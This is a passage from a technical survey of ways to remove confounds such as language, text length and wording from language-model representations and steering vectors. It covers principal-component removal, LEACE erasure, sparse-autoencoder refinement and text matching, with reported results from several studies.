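*Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) applied both operations to 1,200 sentences that express 40 properties, such as "hot", in five languages. Before correction, the cosines depended mainly on language. A search test used activations from halfway through each model to find a sentence's match among 40 candidates in another language, where guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. Removing top components raised the success rate from 22.5% to 60.8% in a Llama model and from 22.0% to 33.0% in a Gemma model. Each property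 appears in only 30 of the sentences, so no single property was likely to be a top component.

Sentences about the same property became consistently more similar than other sentences only after at least four components were removed, except in two layers of the Gemma model, where this was true without any correction. This may be because the averages of five languages can differ along at most four directions.

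The same mean-pooled vectors gave very different results under a whitened distance. Exact translations were still the closest pairs, but in 84% to 100% of layers, free rewordings such as "The object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature" were on average further apart than sentences about unrelated properties. Godoy Ortiz explains that whitening magnifies the low-variance directions along which rewordings differ.

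### Erasing a measured confound

If the researcher can label or measure the confound, there is no need to guess which components contain it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average vector. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It whitens the vectors, projects out the directions that correlate with the confound, and undoes the whitening. For a single number such as text length $n$, the three steps reduce to

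$$r(x)=x-\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}\,c,\qquad c=\operatorname{Cov}(x,n),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of the vectors. The numerator is the best linear prediction of how far a text's length is from the average. After the edit, the vectors have no covariance with length.

The result again depends on the texts used to estimate $c$. In the earlier first-token example, all texts with the concept have 10 tokens and all others have 20. Estimating $c$ from these texts makes it parallel to the difference in means, (50, 2), so erasing length also erases the concept. Neutral texts of many lengths would give a $c$ along coordinate 1, and the corrected difference would be (0, 2).

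The method leaves nonlinear traces. For example, a coordinate might be 3 or −3 in short texts and 1 or −1 in long ones, with each sign equally likely. Both averages are zero, so a linear classifier can't use the coordinate to tell short texts from long ones, but its square is 9 for short texts and 1 for long ones. Mean pooling produces this kind of pattern by itself because short texts give noisier averages, but noise alone cannot bias a difference in means.

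A curved relationship with length can still make two sets of texts differ. If a coordinate averages 2 in short and long texts and −1 in medium ones, it may have no covariance with length, yet a set of medium texts will differ from a mixture of short and long ones. Sorting the neutral texts into length bands and erasing the band labels would solve this. Every band would then have the same average, so differences in the proportions of each band would no longer matter.

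Tests of the method on pooled vectors have mostly used text-embedding models and confounds other than length. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) erased information about language or source from document vectors. In one multilingual search test, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was their counterpart rose from 0.18 to 0.83. They caution that confounds without labels remain, and that erasure can distort wanted content related to the erased confound.

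Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, checked how much of the confound remained after correction. The table shows how well newly trained classifiers could still detect the language of Swiss court summaries, and how often a search returned a summary's counterpart in the top ten results.

| Correction | AUROC, linear classifier | AUROC, neural network | Counterpart in top ten |
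|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 49% |
| LEACE with language labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 97% |
| Removing the top 22 or 23 components | 0.600 | 0.817 | 88% |

After LEACE, a neural network could still identify the language easily, but the search worked almost perfectly. Removing more than twenty components made the language harder for the network to identify, but also made the search somewhat worse. The linear AUROC stays above 0.5 because the correction makes the averages exactly equal only in the texts used to fit it.

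Removing two components worked nearly as well for search as LEACE did, because the three languages differ mainly along those two directions. But how much two components capture depends on the model. For US Supreme Court summaries from three sources, the top two components captured 87% of the linear information about source in one embedding model and 27% in another. In the second model, removing the top component did not reduce the linear AUROC.

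### Refinement with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, each with a short description. This suggests a more selective correction, listing the features in a difference vector and removing those unrelated to the concept.

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors? (2024)* warns that feeding a steering vector directly into an autoencoder can give misleading results. One reason is that the autoencoder cannot assign negative amounts to features, but a difference contains a negative amount of any feature that is stronger in the negative texts. Encoding the positive and negative states separately and then subtracting the feature amounts avoids this problem.

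*Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features between positive and negative texts for five behaviours in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 50 contrast pairs each. GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of all features that were more active in the positive texts. On average, it judged 7.6 relevant and 104 irrelevant, including features for "numeric values" and expressions of gratitude. The number of irrelevant features is surprisingly high, given that both texts in a pair contain the same question. But the list includes any feature with even a slightly positive average difference, and with 50 pairs many of these differences could be sampling noise.

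Subtracting the irrelevant features raised the average steering success rate from 45.6% to 49.2%. With 50 test questions per behaviour, that is nine more successes out of 250. Adding relevant features missing from the training texts helped more, and doing both raised the rate to 56.4%. Wang and colleagues tuned the strengths separately for each behaviour, which could account for some of the gain.

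The subtraction can also overcorrect. It weights each irrelevant feature by its activity in the positive texts rather than by how much more active it is there than in the negative texts. A feature with activity 5.1 in the positive texts and 5.0 in the negative texts therefore gets a large weight, although it hardly contributes to the difference. Subtracting an equal number of randomly chosen features would test whether the judgments of relevance matter.

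Kiepura and colleagues made this kind of comparison for document vectors. They used autoencoder directions to erase language or source, and compared the result with removing enough principal components to change the vectors by the same amount. Removing principal components hid language or source from linear classifiers better, on average, in all six settings. Using autoencoder directions preserved document search or clustering better in three settings and worse in one, so neither method was clearly more selective.

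### Separating wording from meaning

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, use examples to define what counts as a confound. They start from a sentence such as "What is the official language of France?" and collect paraphrases as well as edits that change the meaning, such as asking about the currency instead. They subtract the original's last-token hidden state from each variant's and look for directions $v$ that maximise

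$$\frac{v^\top S_{\text{change}}\,v}{v^\top (S_{\text{para}}+\varepsilon I)\,v},$$

where $S_{\text{change}}$ and $S_{\text{para}}$ are the averages of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the differences $\Delta$ of each type, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The best directions form the "invariant" part of the hidden state, which should carry meaning, and everything else forms the "nuisance" part.

They then replaced one part of a sentence's hidden state with the same part from a held-out variant, and measured the change in the next-token probabilities (KL divergence). The results for Llama 3 8B are typical of the nine models:

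| Part replaced | Variant is a paraphrase | Variant has a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Nuisance | 0.138 | 0.114 |

Replacing the invariant part changes the output much more when the meaning differs. This partly follows from how Dasgupta and colleagues chose the directions, since the hidden states of sentences with different meanings are further apart along them. Equally large changes along other directions would be a useful control. Replacing the nuisance part also changes the output, by a similar amount whether or not the meaning differs. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that this part mixes wording with some leftover meaning, so discarding it could lose some of the concept. In a smaller test at one early layer, mean pooling also distinguished the two kinds of variant, but paraphrases changed the output more than they did with last-token pooling.

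They computed a separate set of directions for each of 1,400 starting sentences, so the method does not provide one general filter. It also depends on what the researcher counts as a paraphrase. Their paraphrases include switches between formal and casual style, so someone looking for a formality direction would need other examples. With these, formality would be treated as unwanted variation.

### Matching texts at construction

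Matching extends the idea of contrast pairs to every confound the researcher can control. To study anger, one writer could produce an angry and a calm version of each passage, with the same source, format and number of tokens. The researcher then does not need to know where the model encodes length or whether it does so linearly.

In the second experiment of *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz compared phrases that narrow a meaning, such as "certified annual environmental audit report", with phrases that only add expected details, such as "written dated formal official report". Extra words would normally lengthen the sentence, so Godoy Ortiz adjusted each sentence by hand to keep the lengths similar. The average sentence length grew by at most 0.8 tokens from the shortest phrase to the longest.

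In all four models and at every layer, narrowing the meaning moved the mean-pooled average further from its starting point than adding expected details did. Length cannot explain this. The choice of noun cannot explain it either, because the result also held for most of the seven nouns that appeared in both kinds of phrase. Word frequency might explain it, since "environmental audit" is probably rarer than "written dated". The experiment did not include steering, so it does not show whether the model uses these differences.

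Matching one property can also disturb another. Keeping the lengths equal produced some awkward sentences, such as "The role of a form is." The main results held when Godoy Ortiz removed these and sentences containing cues like "more narrowly". If people write the angry texts and a language model rewrites them as calm ones, the difference also includes the model's style. Having the same model write both versions avoids this. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, so texts with equal counts in one model may have different counts in another.

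Selecting existing texts of equal length creates a different problem, because the selected texts may be atypical. If angry messages are usually short, the matched set will contain unusually long angry messages or unusually short calm ones, and the resulting vector may not suit typical messages. Matching also leaves fewer texts, as Nabi found, and therefore more sampling noise.

Matching cannot remove unidentified confounds, and researchers must still decide whether exclamation marks are part of anger. Matching texts on exclamation marks gives a direction for anger without them, which may be too narrow for some purposes.

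When a confound is known but matching is impractical, projection may be enough. In the experiment by Xenos and colleagues, for example, removing the topic direction fully restored the steering score that skewed data had lowered. A researcher could test any correction by building one vector from a small matched set and another from a large unmatched set, then applying the correction to the second vector. If the correction works, it should bring the second vector closer to the first, up to the limit set by split-half agreement.
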